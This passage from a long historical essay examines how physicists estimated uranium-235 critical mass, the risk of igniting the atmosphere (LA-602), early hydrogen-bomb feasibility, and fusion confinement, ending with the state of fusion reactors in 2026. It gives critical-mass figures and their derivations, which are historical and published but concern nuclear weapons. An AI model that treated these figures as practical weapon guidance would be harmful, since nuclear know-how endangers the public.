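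The known value came from measurements by Merle Tuve in Washington, which Niels Bohr and John Wheeler included in their September 1939 *Physical Review* paper setting out the standard theory of fission. Tuve had found a fission cross-section of only 0.003 barns in natural uranium for neutrons of 0.6 MeV. Bohr and Wheeler had shown that neutrons this slow should not split uranium-238, so the fissions had to come from the one nucleus in 140 that was uranium-235. Multiplying by 140 gives about 0.4 barns for uranium-235.

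Peierls knew the paper, because he had mentioned it in a note added to his own, but neither he nor Frisch seems to have noticed Tuve's number. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, did notice it, and thirty years later he still remembered the page it was on. He realised that 10 barns was far too high, but he also suspected that the measured value of 0.4 was too low, because it seemed too far below the geometrical target area of a uranium nucleus, about 1.7 barns. Bohr expected the fission cross-section for fast neutrons to be no larger than that area.

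Someone who read the literature carefully in 1940 could have placed the cross-section between 0.4 and 1.7 barns. The modern value lies inside that range, and 10 barns is about six times the upper end. Pearson's defence is more convincing for the idea that most collisions cause fission, which no experiment on the pure isotope had yet contradicted, than for the 10-barn figure.

Frisch and Peierls would have written a very different memorandum if they had used the correct literature. With their other assumptions unchanged, a cross-section of 1.7 barns gives a critical mass of about 120 kilograms, and Tuve's 0.4 barns gives about nine tonnes. Including scattering would have reduced either figure considerably, but nowhere near to a pound.

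### The MAUD committee

The memorandum reached Henry Tizard, who headed the government's scientific committee on air warfare. He had the physicist G. P. Thomson form a group to look into it, which became the MAUD committee. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, notes the irony that Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, though Thomson arranged for them to be consultants.

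James Chadwick, a committee member, started a programme at the Liverpool cyclotron to measure the cross-sections, and Frisch joined him there. They had only natural uranium, but they could infer the value for uranium-235 from it. In the summer of 1941 the committee estimated that the critical mass was most likely 9 kilograms, with 43 kilograms as a pessimistic value.

Mark Chadwick has collected the numbers behind this estimate and the later ones. All the masses in the table are for a bare sphere and are the figures the physicists themselves reported.

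| Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| MAUD, likely, 1941 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| MAUD, pessimistic, 1941 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 |
| US National Academy, one case, 1941 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Oppenheimer, 1943 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60 |
| Bethe, 1943 | 1.6 | 2 | 83 |
| Modern value | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 |

The two MAUD rows show how sensitive the estimated critical mass was to its inputs. The pessimistic case lowers the fission cross-section by a quarter and the number of neutrons released per fission by a sixth, and assumes that neutrons collide somewhat less often overall. None of these changes is large, but together they raise the critical mass almost fivefold.

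The estimates did not steadily approach the right value. The American academy's committee gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms in November 1941. Three months later Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer settled on 5 kilograms, and by the spring of 1943 Oppenheimer, now directing Los Alamos, was using 60. Mark Chadwick recalculated that figure from Oppenheimer's own inputs and got 77, so the 60 probably contained an arithmetic error. He also points out that the early estimates came close to the truth partly by luck. In 1943 the physicists used a cross-section 20 to 30 per cent too high and a neutron count too low, and the two errors largely cancelled.

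The committee members wrote in their report, which Ptak (2008) reprints, that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief". They conceded that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because nothing happens below the critical size. They were somewhat uncertain about that size, but thought it "most unlikely" that their best estimate was wrong enough to overturn their conclusion that a bomb was practicable.

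This argument was sounder than the estimate it supported. The true critical mass is five times the value they thought most likely and slightly above their pessimistic one, but their conclusion still held. In October 1941 James Chadwick told two American visitors that pure uranium-235, if anyone could make it, had a 99 per cent chance of giving an explosive reaction. Less than three years earlier, Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent.

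### Why a bad estimate led to a good decision

The memorandum first led to a committee and a set of inexpensive measurements, which corrected the 600-gram estimate before anyone spent large sums. About sixteen months after the memorandum, the British had an estimate within a factor of about five of the true value.

Errors in the critical mass also affected the bomb's feasibility much less than errors in the cross-section affected the critical mass. Frisch and Peierls estimated that about 100,000 separating tubes would produce 100 grams of fairly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kilograms about fifteen months. Even with this 75-fold error, the uranium could be produced soon enough to matter in a long war, and the bomb would not be too heavy to carry. The committee had to know whether a bomb needed kilograms or tonnes of uranium-235, and both masses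 were well under a tonne.

Frisch and Peierls were also lucky. If they had used Tuve's measurement and changed nothing else, they would have arrived at nine tonnes, which their tubes would have taken nearly 250 years to make. They could reasonably have dropped the idea, even though Tuve's number was only about three times too low, while theirs was eight times too high. A pessimistic error can last much longer than an optimistic one, because an exciting prospect gives people a reason to check the number, while nobody measures a cross-section for a bomb that seems out of the question.

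The committee underestimated how long a bomb would take. It reported that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose. The first uranium bomb was ready in the summer of 1945, after the United States had taken over most of the work.

### Heisenberg's eighty collisions

Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, was the leading scientist in the German uranium project. In the summer of 1945 the British interned him with nine colleagues at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August the prisoners heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima.

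Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. That evening, after the BBC had given details, he explained to Otto Hahn how such a bomb would work. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, print the conversation. His reasoning went as follows:

1. In pure uranium-235 each neutron makes two others, so the number doubles with every round of collisions. It takes 80 doublings to reach 10^24, roughly the number of nuclei that have to split in a large explosion.
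2. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions.
3. It sets off in a random direction after each collision. A particle that wanders in this way typically ends up √N steps from its starting point after N steps. The square root of 80 is about 9, and 9 steps of 6 centimetres make 54 centimetres.
4. The lump must therefore have a radius of about 54 centimetres.

Heisenberg said that this "would be about a ton", but a uranium sphere of that radius weighs more than twelve tonnes, and Bernstein and Cassidy point out that no bomber of the war could have lifted it. His value for the mean free path was also too short, which happened to reduce his error. A neutron in uranium-235 travels about 17 centimetres on average before it causes a fission, and with that number his method gives about 280 tonnes.

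The method fails because it requires a lump so large that the chain stays inside for all 80 rounds with hardly any losses. A bomb can lose neutrons in every round, and the number inside will still grow as long as more than one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. The critical size depends on this balance within a single round, not on the number of rounds. Heisenberg's sphere would certainly have been large enough, so his result is an upper bound on the critical mass, but he presented it as the amount needed.

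A better rough guess is that the critical radius is about one mean free path. Heisenberg's figure of 6 centimetres for the mean free path then gives a sphere of about 17 kilograms. (Bernstein and Cassidy mistakenly give 1 kilogram.) Heisenberg's critical radius was nine times larger, which made his mass about 700 times larger.

On 14 August Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with the correct theory, which balanced the neutrons that fission produces against those that escape. He now found a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres, or about 19 kilograms of uranium. His sphere was surrounded by a material that reflects neutrons, so its critical mass should be less than the 46 kilograms for a bare sphere. According to Joseph McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, Heisenberg had essentially reproduced the calculation that Robert Serber presented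 at Los Alamos in 1943, except that he knew only that the fission cross-section was between 0.5 and 2.5 barns.

### Did he get it wrong during the war?

The historian Paul Lawrence Rose thought Heisenberg made the random-walk mistake early in the war and kept to it until Hiroshima. In *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, Rose writes of Heisenberg's "misunderstanding of the critical mass", which Heisenberg had calculated to be tons. If Rose is right, Germany may have failed to pursue a bomb because its best physicist miscalculated the critical mass.

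The most direct evidence for this is a recollection by Charles Frank, a British scientific intelligence adviser. Thomas Powers, a journalist who defends Heisenberg, quoted it in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. Frank remembered that Heisenberg began his August lecture with the crude calculation and presented it as the way he had worked out the problem for a conference in 1940. Frank put "I think" in front of almost every part of this. He also remembered the result as five tons and dated the lecture to the day after the prisoners heard about Hiroshima, but it took place eight days after.

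Rose also relied on Heisenberg's report to the German army in the winter of 1939–40. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, checked the mathematics and concluded that Rose had misread the report. It contains a ratio that compares the neutrons escaping from a reactor with those supplied by an outside source. Rose took the supplied neutrons to be those produced by fission inside the uranium, and based his account of Heisenberg's mistaken definition on that reading. The report has no calculation for a bomb, by random walk or any other method. It does have a formula for the critical radius of a reactor, and McCauley showed that the formula of August 1945 is the same one, so by then Heisenberg had had the right formula for almost six years.

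Several pieces of evidence suggest that Germans were thinking in kilograms during the war:

- An anonymous report to the army in February 1942 gave a critical mass of 10 to 100 kilograms.
- At Farm Hall, Hahn asked Heisenberg why he used to say that one needed 50 kilograms and now said two tons.
- Heisenberg recalled telling Field Marshal Erhard Milch in June 1942 that the active part of a bomb able to destroy a city would be about the size of a pineapple.
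- The physicist Manfred von Ardenne remembered hearing from Heisenberg and Hahn that a few kilograms would be enough.

The 1942 report is the strongest of these because it dates from the time, while the others depend on memory. Nobody knows who produced its estimate or how. Meyer and Schwarz believe that it must have been Heisenberg, and therefore that he knew the right order of magnitude and hid it at Farm Hall. They suggest that he suspected hidden microphones and wanted to keep German knowledge to bargain with. This is hard to reconcile with the transcripts. When a colleague wondered about microphones in July, Heisenberg laughed and said that the British were too old-fashioned for that. He also explained the correct theory in a lecture eight days after the news of Hiroshima, which he would hardly have done if he were protecting a secret.

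The simplest explanation is Heisenberg's own, that he had never calculated the amount. Before he got to the 80 collisions, he had guessed that the Americans might be separating 30 kilograms a year. Hahn asked whether they would need that much. Heisenberg thought so, but added that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could get pure uranium-235. He mentioned two tons, 30 kilograms and one ton in one evening, as one would expect of somebody without a settled figure.

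Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, also concluded that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that Bethe took the wrong explanation, followed by the right one a week later, as proof. Edward Teller, another Los Alamos physicist, told Web of Stories that he had made the same mistake at first and had found it within a few months. He inferred that Heisenberg, who was at least as able, had never seriously tried. The 2025 comparison of early calculations also finds that Heisenberg apparently made none for a bomb before August 1945.

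This doesn't explain Frank's memory, and Heisenberg may well have used the random walk to make a quick guess in 1940. But a wrong critical mass is very unlikely to have decided the matter for Germany. The German army's estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms in February 1942 was about as good as the American academy's estimate of 2 to 100 kilograms three months earlier, yet the two countries made opposite decisions.

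The prisoners' conversations on 6 August suggest that the real obstacle was separating the isotope. In the German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the chemist Paul Harteck says that they could never have employed 56,000 workers. Heisenberg says that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men. The prisoners had an obvious interest in explaining their failure this way, but Niels Bohr, who had no failure to explain, had reached the same judgement before the war.

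### Turning a country into a factory

Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 is difficult because the two are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent. In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, Teller recalled a meeting at which Bohr told him, Szilard and others that they would never get the material unless they "wanted to turn the whole country into a factory".

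Bohr later described his position more carefully in a letter to Heisenberg, which he drafted after 1957 and never sent. In the letter, reproduced in *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, he wrote that it had been obvious to him since 1939 that separated uranium could make a bomb. He wrote that he had described a bomb's effects in a public lecture in Birmingham that June, adding that the technical preparations would be so large that nobody knew how soon they could be completed. His son Aage remembered him as still sceptical for the same reason when Heisenberg visited him in occupied Copenhagen in 1941. In his account of that visit, in the American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen*, Heisenberg said he told Bohr that a bomb was "possible in principle" but might take a "terrific technical effort".

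All these accounts were written after the war, by people who knew the bomb had been built, but they agree that neither man thought physics forbade one. Both men's claims were about how difficult a bomb would be to make, which could be calculated, although in 1939 Bohr had done little of the calculation. The work of producing the material is the amount needed multiplied by the work of separating each gram, and he knew neither number. Frank wrote that at the outbreak of war many scientists would have guessed a critical mass of tons. Hahn recalled at Farm Hall that in 1939 the Americans had separated only a fraction of a milligram. A critical mass is more than 40 million times that.

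Inference's *A Letter* says Bohr was relieved to conclude that nuclear weapons were impossible to produce, because isotope separation would take the resources of an entire country, and comments, "He was right." Separation did take a new industry, but the United States could afford one. The American project cost about two billion dollars, less than 1 per cent of what the country spent on the war, and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, many in the separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Frisch and Peierls had no better idea of the cost than Bohr. They admitted that they lacked the experience of large chemical plants to estimate it, but still wrote that it was "certainly not prohibitive". They were also assuming that a bomb needed a pound of uranium, when it needed a hundred times as much.

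Bohr's forecast of an enormous effort was therefore closer to what happened than theirs. But his conclusion that a bomb could not be built required assuming that no government would pay for that effort. By the end of 1941, two governments had good reason to think that an enemy might.

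## Fusion in the atmosphere, in a bomb and in a power station

A fission chain reaction spreads by neutrons, but fusion, the joining of light nuclei into heavier ones, spreads by heat. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, and the practical way to get enough of them moving that fast is to heat them.

Rutherford was right that protons fired at cold lithium waste nearly all their energy on electrons. In fuel that is hot throughout, a collision that fails to cause fusion only passes energy from one particle to another, and the energy stays in the fuel until it escapes as heat. So fusion keeps itself going if the burning fuel gains heat faster than it loses it. Physicists have had to work out whether this would happen in the Earth's atmosphere, in a hydrogen bomb and in a power station, and they got the answer right at the first attempt only for the atmosphere.

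### Heat gained and heat lost

At fusion temperatures, electrons separate from their nuclei, forming a gas called a plasma. The plasma loses heat mainly because electrons emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them and because hot particles escape into cooler surroundings.

Suppose the plasma is so large that few particles reach the edge, but transparent enough for the X-rays to escape. Fusion and radiation both depend on how often particles meet, so both rates grow with the square of the density. Squeezing the gas speeds them up equally, so only a change in temperature can make one overtake the other. For an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, fusion overtakes radiation at about 50 million degrees.

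Air is a far worse fuel than hydrogen. A nitrogen nucleus has seven times the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so two of them repel each other 49 times as strongly at the same distance. A nitrogen plasma also loses heat to X-rays 343 times as fast as a hydrogen plasma with the same temperature and number of nuclei. Each nitrogen nucleus deflects electrons more sharply, which multiplies the radiation by 49, and there are seven times as many electrons.

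### Whether the air could burn

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to discuss bomb physics, and Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set off fusion between nitrogen nuclei in the air. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer got "quite excited" and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely".

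Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Compton wrote in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer had concluded they would need experiments to rule out the danger (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The measurements came about ten years later, long after the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945.

The fullest calculation to survive is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. It is usually known by its number, LA-602. Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war, but it is not clear how closely the earlier argument matched this one. The authors made a policy of exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure:

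1. They assumed that every reaction gave 17.7 MeV, the most that two nitrogen nuclei could pass on to the fragments by turning into magnesium and helium.
2. They took the cross-section to be the full geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns. In one version they applied it even to slow collisions, as if the nuclei did not repel each other.
3. They assumed that all the energy stayed where the reaction released it, and heated the air there.
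4. They compared this gain with the energy that the electrons would radiate away.

The loss was greater than the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, called the safety factor, is very large at ordinary bomb temperatures. It falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, a temperature of over 100 billion degrees.

The margin of 1.6 is safer than it may seem after Frisch and Peierls's eightfold error in a cross-section, because they used a best guess and LA-602 used something close to the highest possible value. The geometrical size of a nucleus isn't a strict limit on its cross-section. Deuterium and tritium react with a cross-section many times larger than their size, which is possible because slow, light nuclei have long quantum wavelengths. Nitrogen nuclei colliding at 10 MeV have wavelengths much shorter than their own width, so for them the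 geometrical size is a fairly safe bound.

The air would also never get that hot. Wiescher and Langanke give the temperature that a nuclear explosion produces in the air as a few million degrees, less than a ten-thousandth of the temperature at which the margin is smallest. According to the abstract reproduced in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the higher temperature could be reached only by bombs far larger than any then under consideration, with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. A block of uranium that size would weigh about 19,000 tonnes. Even then, according to the same abstract, X-rays crossing a large ball of hot air would collide with electrons and carry off still more energy.

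The report considered a simple kind of burning and conceded a "distant" possibility that a more complex kind might keep itself going. It warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactivity. It ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had no satisfactory basis in experiment.

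In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing cross-sections. For secrecy, its managers did not tell the young physicists who used it what the measurements were for. Nitrogen nuclei turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to burn a planet's air or oceans. The Earth's oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium as they have, and igniting them would then take a bomb of 20 million megatons, while the largest ever tested yielded about 50 megatons.

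### Three in a million

A story persists that the physicists went ahead with the first test after calculating a small chance that it would destroy the world. It comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. Versions of the story give numbers that differ by a factor of nine, and they disagree about whether the number was a calculated risk or a limit chosen in advance. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating the odds as slightly less than one in three million. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he set a limit of three in a million beforehand. The physicist H. C. Dudley also wrote of three in a million when he revived the story in 1975.

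Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the air. According to Bethe, Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, and had kept worrying. No surviving calculation gives either figure, and it is hard to imagine one that could. LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow and involves no randomness. Either the air can sustain burning or it cannot, which is what Bethe meant when he wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities".

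That is right about the air, but whoever decides whether to explode the bomb also needs to know how far to trust the calculation. Any probability here has to measure the chance that the physicists made a mistake or left something out. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when an argument puts a risk at almost nothing, most of the remaining risk lies in the possibility that the argument is wrong. Suppose a calculation like Bethe's has one chance in a thousand of containing a serious error, and that if it does, the air has one chance in a thousand of burning. The total risk is then one in a million, however firmly the calculation rules the danger out.

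The physicists' own words suggest that they had some doubt of this kind. Soon after the war, Time reported Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", which is weaker than "no chance whatever". Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because their conclusions about the test had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to present it as less risky. Good physicists at Los Alamos did sometimes overlook things. In March 1954 they expected about 6 megatons from a test in the Pacific and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would take no part in the reactions.

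The case for safety could survive one mistake of that size. The nuclei repel each other too strongly, the electrons radiate too fast, and the bomb cannot heat enough air, and a single error would be unlikely to undo all three. Trinity would have been safe even if the estimated cross-section had been several times too low, because the air never came near the temperature at which the margin was thin. I think this temperature gap, rather than the factor of 1.6, was the strongest argument for safety.

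The physicists also took some of the precautions such a decision demands. They chose pessimistic values for the uncertain numbers and wrote down what they had not covered. But they measured the missing cross-section only afterwards, and they did not have an outsider check their work. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, worried about a planned underwater test, wrote to Bethe that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

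### The first hydrogen-bomb scheme

The Berkeley group had been discussing fusion because Teller wanted to use it in a weapon. Bethe told Horgan that the original idea was to use the heat of an atomic bomb to ignite a large vessel of deuterium. In 1942 the group thought this might be very easy, but they later found that it was very difficult.

The scheme still looked promising when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether to start a crash programme. The members opposed one, largely on moral grounds, but thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". They warned that only a full test would show whether a given design worked. In January 1950 President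 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

Within months, the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett at Los Alamos calculated the first stages of the burning by hand, using slide rules and desk calculators. They found that the fuel would not ignite as planned. Ulam and Fermi then studied whether the burning would spread once started, and concluded that it would probably die out. John von Neumann and others ran a fuller version of the calculation on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and the results supported the hand calculation. The deuterium lost heat faster than fusion could replace it.

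Earlier estimates had been more hopeful because the problem was too big for the methods of the time. Temperature, motion, radiation and reactions all change together, and a theorist working by hand has to hold some of them fixed. The physical laws and most of the numbers were the same in 1950 as in 1946, but by 1950 researchers had done more of the calculation.

Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different arrangement. The United States tested a device that used it on 1 November 1952, and the yield was about 10 megatons. Oppenheimer later called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing", but said the new one was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against it on technical grounds.

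So the committee's forecast came true in three years, although the design its members were considering would have failed. They may have allowed for someone finding a better one, since they gave odds for "the weapon" and not for a particular design. They may instead have been lucky, and one success isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The 1950 calculations were as sound as LA-602, and both found that a fuel would lose heat too fast to burn. LA-602's conclusion was final because the atmosphere's composition and density are fixed. The 1950 calculations ruled out only one arrangement of the bomb, and designers were free to try others, so that conclusion lasted about a year. The designers' trouble with deuterium also made the atmosphere look even safer, because deuterium is far easier to ignite than nitrogen and they had been trying to ignite it on purpose.

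### Lawson's criterion

A power station has to keep the fuel burning without blowing itself up, so it can use only a small amount of plasma, which has to be held in place. The plasma loses heat through its edge as well as by radiation. In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic research centre at Harwell, worked out how well a reactor has to hold its heat.

The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium. Konopinski had suggested this pair at the Berkeley meeting, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Each fusion releases 17.6 MeV. A neutron carries 14.1 MeV of this out of the plasma, and a helium nucleus carries the other 3.5 MeV, which can heat the fuel.

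Let n be the number of nuclei in a cubic metre, half of them deuterium and half tritium, and let T be the temperature in units of energy. Each deuterium nucleus has n/2 tritium nuclei to meet, so the number of fusions per second is n²R/4, where R combines the cross-section with the speed of the collisions. If E is the 3.5 MeV that stays behind,

heat gained per second = n²RE/4

The nuclei and electrons together hold an energy of 3nT. The confinement time, τ, is the stored heat divided by the rate at which it leaks away. A plasma with a confinement time of two seconds loses heat at a rate that would empty it in two seconds.

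heat lost per second = 3nT/τ

The plasma keeps itself hot if the first quantity is at least as large as the second, which gives

n × τ ≥ 12T/(RE)

This is the modern form, for a plasma that needs no outside heating. Lawson got a similar figure for a power station that kept its fuel hot by feeding back a third of its output. The table also accounts for energy lost as X-rays, and gives the confinement time for a density of 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre, which is typical of reactors that hold the plasma with magnets.

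| Temperature (million degrees) | n × τ needed (seconds per cubic metre) | Confinement time needed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 34 |
| 116 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 3.4 |
| 174 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.0 |
| 232 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1.7 |

Designers could choose the density and the temperature, within limits, and experimenters could measure R with an accelerator. The decisive parameter was τ, because nobody knew how fast a hot plasma would leak through a magnetic field.

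### Two decades

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He predicted that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. He offered no calculation, but recent history gave the forecast some support. The hydrogen bomb had gone from a failed design to a test in two years, and power reactors were working little more than ten years after the Chicago pile.

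The first announcement of success came less than three years later, from Harwell in January 1958. A ring-shaped machine there, called ZETA, had passed a large current through deuterium gas, and the current's magnetic field had squeezed and heated the gas. The gas gave off neutrons, as fusing deuterium should. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas.

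In May, Harwell withdrew the claim. In a gas that is hot throughout, nuclei collide from every direction, so the neutrons should have the same average energy in every direction. Physicists found that ZETA's neutrons had more energy travelling one way along the ring than the other. Instabilities in the plasma had accelerated a small number of nuclei, which then hit slower ones. The fusion was real, but it was the kind that Cockcroft and Walton had produced in lithium, and it wasted energy for the same reason. Even if the neutrons had come from uniformly hot plasma, a power station would still have been a long way off. Harwell had put the temperature at about 5 million degrees, a tenth of what even a perfectly insulated plasma needs.

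ZETA's instabilities were one sign of a wider problem. A charged particle spirals round a magnetic field line, and in the simplest theory it moves outwards only when a collision knocks it onto another line. On this theory, a plasma one metre in radius, at 116 million degrees in a strong field of 5 tesla, would hold its heat for minutes, though it needs to do so for only 3.4 seconds.

During the war, David Bohm had studied magnetic methods of separating uranium and found that his plasmas leaked far faster than collisions could explain. The formula he proposed predicts a confinement time of about a thousandth of a second for the same one-metre plasma. The required time lay between this and the prediction based on collisions, which was about 100,000 times longer. Turbulence caused the extra leakage. Small waves and eddies grow in the plasma and carry heat outwards, as boiling water carries heat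 up from the bottom of a pan.

Bohm published his formula in 1949, six years before Bhabha spoke, so researchers already had a warning. Most had not expected the leak to be so general, and their machines kept losing heat at about Bohm's rate through much of the 1960s. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine in which a current through the plasma supplies part of the magnetic field. British physicists took a laser to Moscow to check the reported temperature and confirmed it in 1969.

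Nobody in all this time had reason to doubt that fusion could release energy, because it powers the Sun. But the Sun is very different from a power station, and it doesn't show whether fusion can keep a few hundred cubic metres of plasma hot inside a building. The Sun's core produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, which is less than a human body produces per unit of volume. The Sun stays hot because it is enormous and opaque. According to Wiescher and Langanke, energy takes millions of years to work its way out.

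Physicists have dealt with turbulence mostly by measuring it. Without a theory that could predict τ, designers fitted a formula to results from many tokamaks and extrapolated it to larger ones, as the Wrights had designed wings from their wind-tunnel tables. In 1982 experimenters discovered that a plasma can switch suddenly into a calmer state that holds heat better if it is heated strongly enough. For over forty years it remained hard to predict how much heating was needed. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reports that a Swiss group has published a model that calculates the heating needed.

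### A thousand joules

The other main approach uses no magnets. A laser compresses and heats a small capsule of fuel, which burns before it can fly apart. At a density of 10^31 nuclei per cubic metre, Lawson's criterion requires a confinement time of only about 20 trillionths of a second.

John Nuckolls of Livermore proposed laser fusion some sixty years ago. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, recalls that Nuckolls expected to need about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took two million. Nuckolls had worked with a pencil and a one-dimensional computer model, in which the capsule stays a perfect sphere as it shrinks. A real capsule shrinks unevenly, and cold material mixes into the hot centre.

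Nuckolls's error took half a century to correct because each check needed a bigger laser, whereas cheap measurements had soon corrected most of Frisch and Peierls's. Livermore built a series of larger lasers, ending with the National Ignition Facility (NIF), which began operating in 2009. Its planners expected ignition by 2012, but NIF did not achieve it until 2022.

In December 2022 NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to a target and the fusion released 3.15 MJ, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. It was the first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than it took to drive the target. The record shot, on 7 April 2025, gave 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ, a gain of 4.13. According to the laboratory's annual report, LLNL (2026), operators have since limited the laser to 1.9 MJ while they repair its optics, and a planned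 upgrade to 2.6 MJ could raise the yield above 30 MJ.

These gains count only the laser light that reaches the target. NIF draws about 300 MJ of electricity for each shot, so the record shot returned about 3 per cent of it, as heat. A power station has to satisfy

gain × laser efficiency × efficiency of turning heat into electricity > 1

NIF's laser turns about 0.7 per cent of its electricity into light on the target. If a generator turned 40 per cent of the heat back into electricity, the gain would have to be about 360 to break even. With a laser that was 10 per cent efficient, a gain of 25 would be enough. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day. But NIF exists to study nuclear weapons, and its builders never meant it to be efficient, so its figures don't show how difficult laser fusion is in general.

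### Reactors in late 2026

No magnetic machine has yet released more fusion power than it took to heat the plasma. The best result is still from the Joint European Torus in England, which produced 16 megawatts in 1997 from 24 megawatts of heating. Two tokamaks designed to do much better are now under construction.

ITER, which the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France, should give 500 megawatts of fusion power for 50 megawatts of heating. On 25–26 November 2026 its engineers lowered the seventh of the reactor core's nine segments into place, with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). They expect to install the last two by the middle of 2027. The sixth went in almost six months early, as World Nuclear News'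 *In pictures* (2026) reported in July, but the project as a whole is very late. The partners first aimed to switch the machine on in 2016. Their 2024 schedule puts the first experiments in 2034 and the use of tritium in 2039.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a much smaller tokamak called SPARC. The pressure that a magnetic field can hold grows as the square of the field's strength, and fusion power grows roughly as the square of the pressure, so doubling the field can give sixteen times the power from the same volume. SPARC's field is more than twice as strong as ITER's because it uses superconductors that were not available when ITER's designers chose their magnets. In August 2026 the company's chief executive said the machine was about 80 per cent complete, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*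 (Trabish, 2026).

Private investors are putting a lot of money into fusion. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) calls the latest round the largest for any fusion company since the same firm raised $1.8 billion in 2021. Dina (2026), in *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, attributes investors' interest to the electricity that AI data centres need, and notes that people have always mocked fusion as "30 years away". On the company's own blog, Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, predicts that SPARC will be the second machine, after NIF, to get more energy from fusion than it puts into the fuel. The company has an obvious interest in making this prediction, but the prediction extrapolates less far than Bhabha's did because it draws on decades of confinement measurements.

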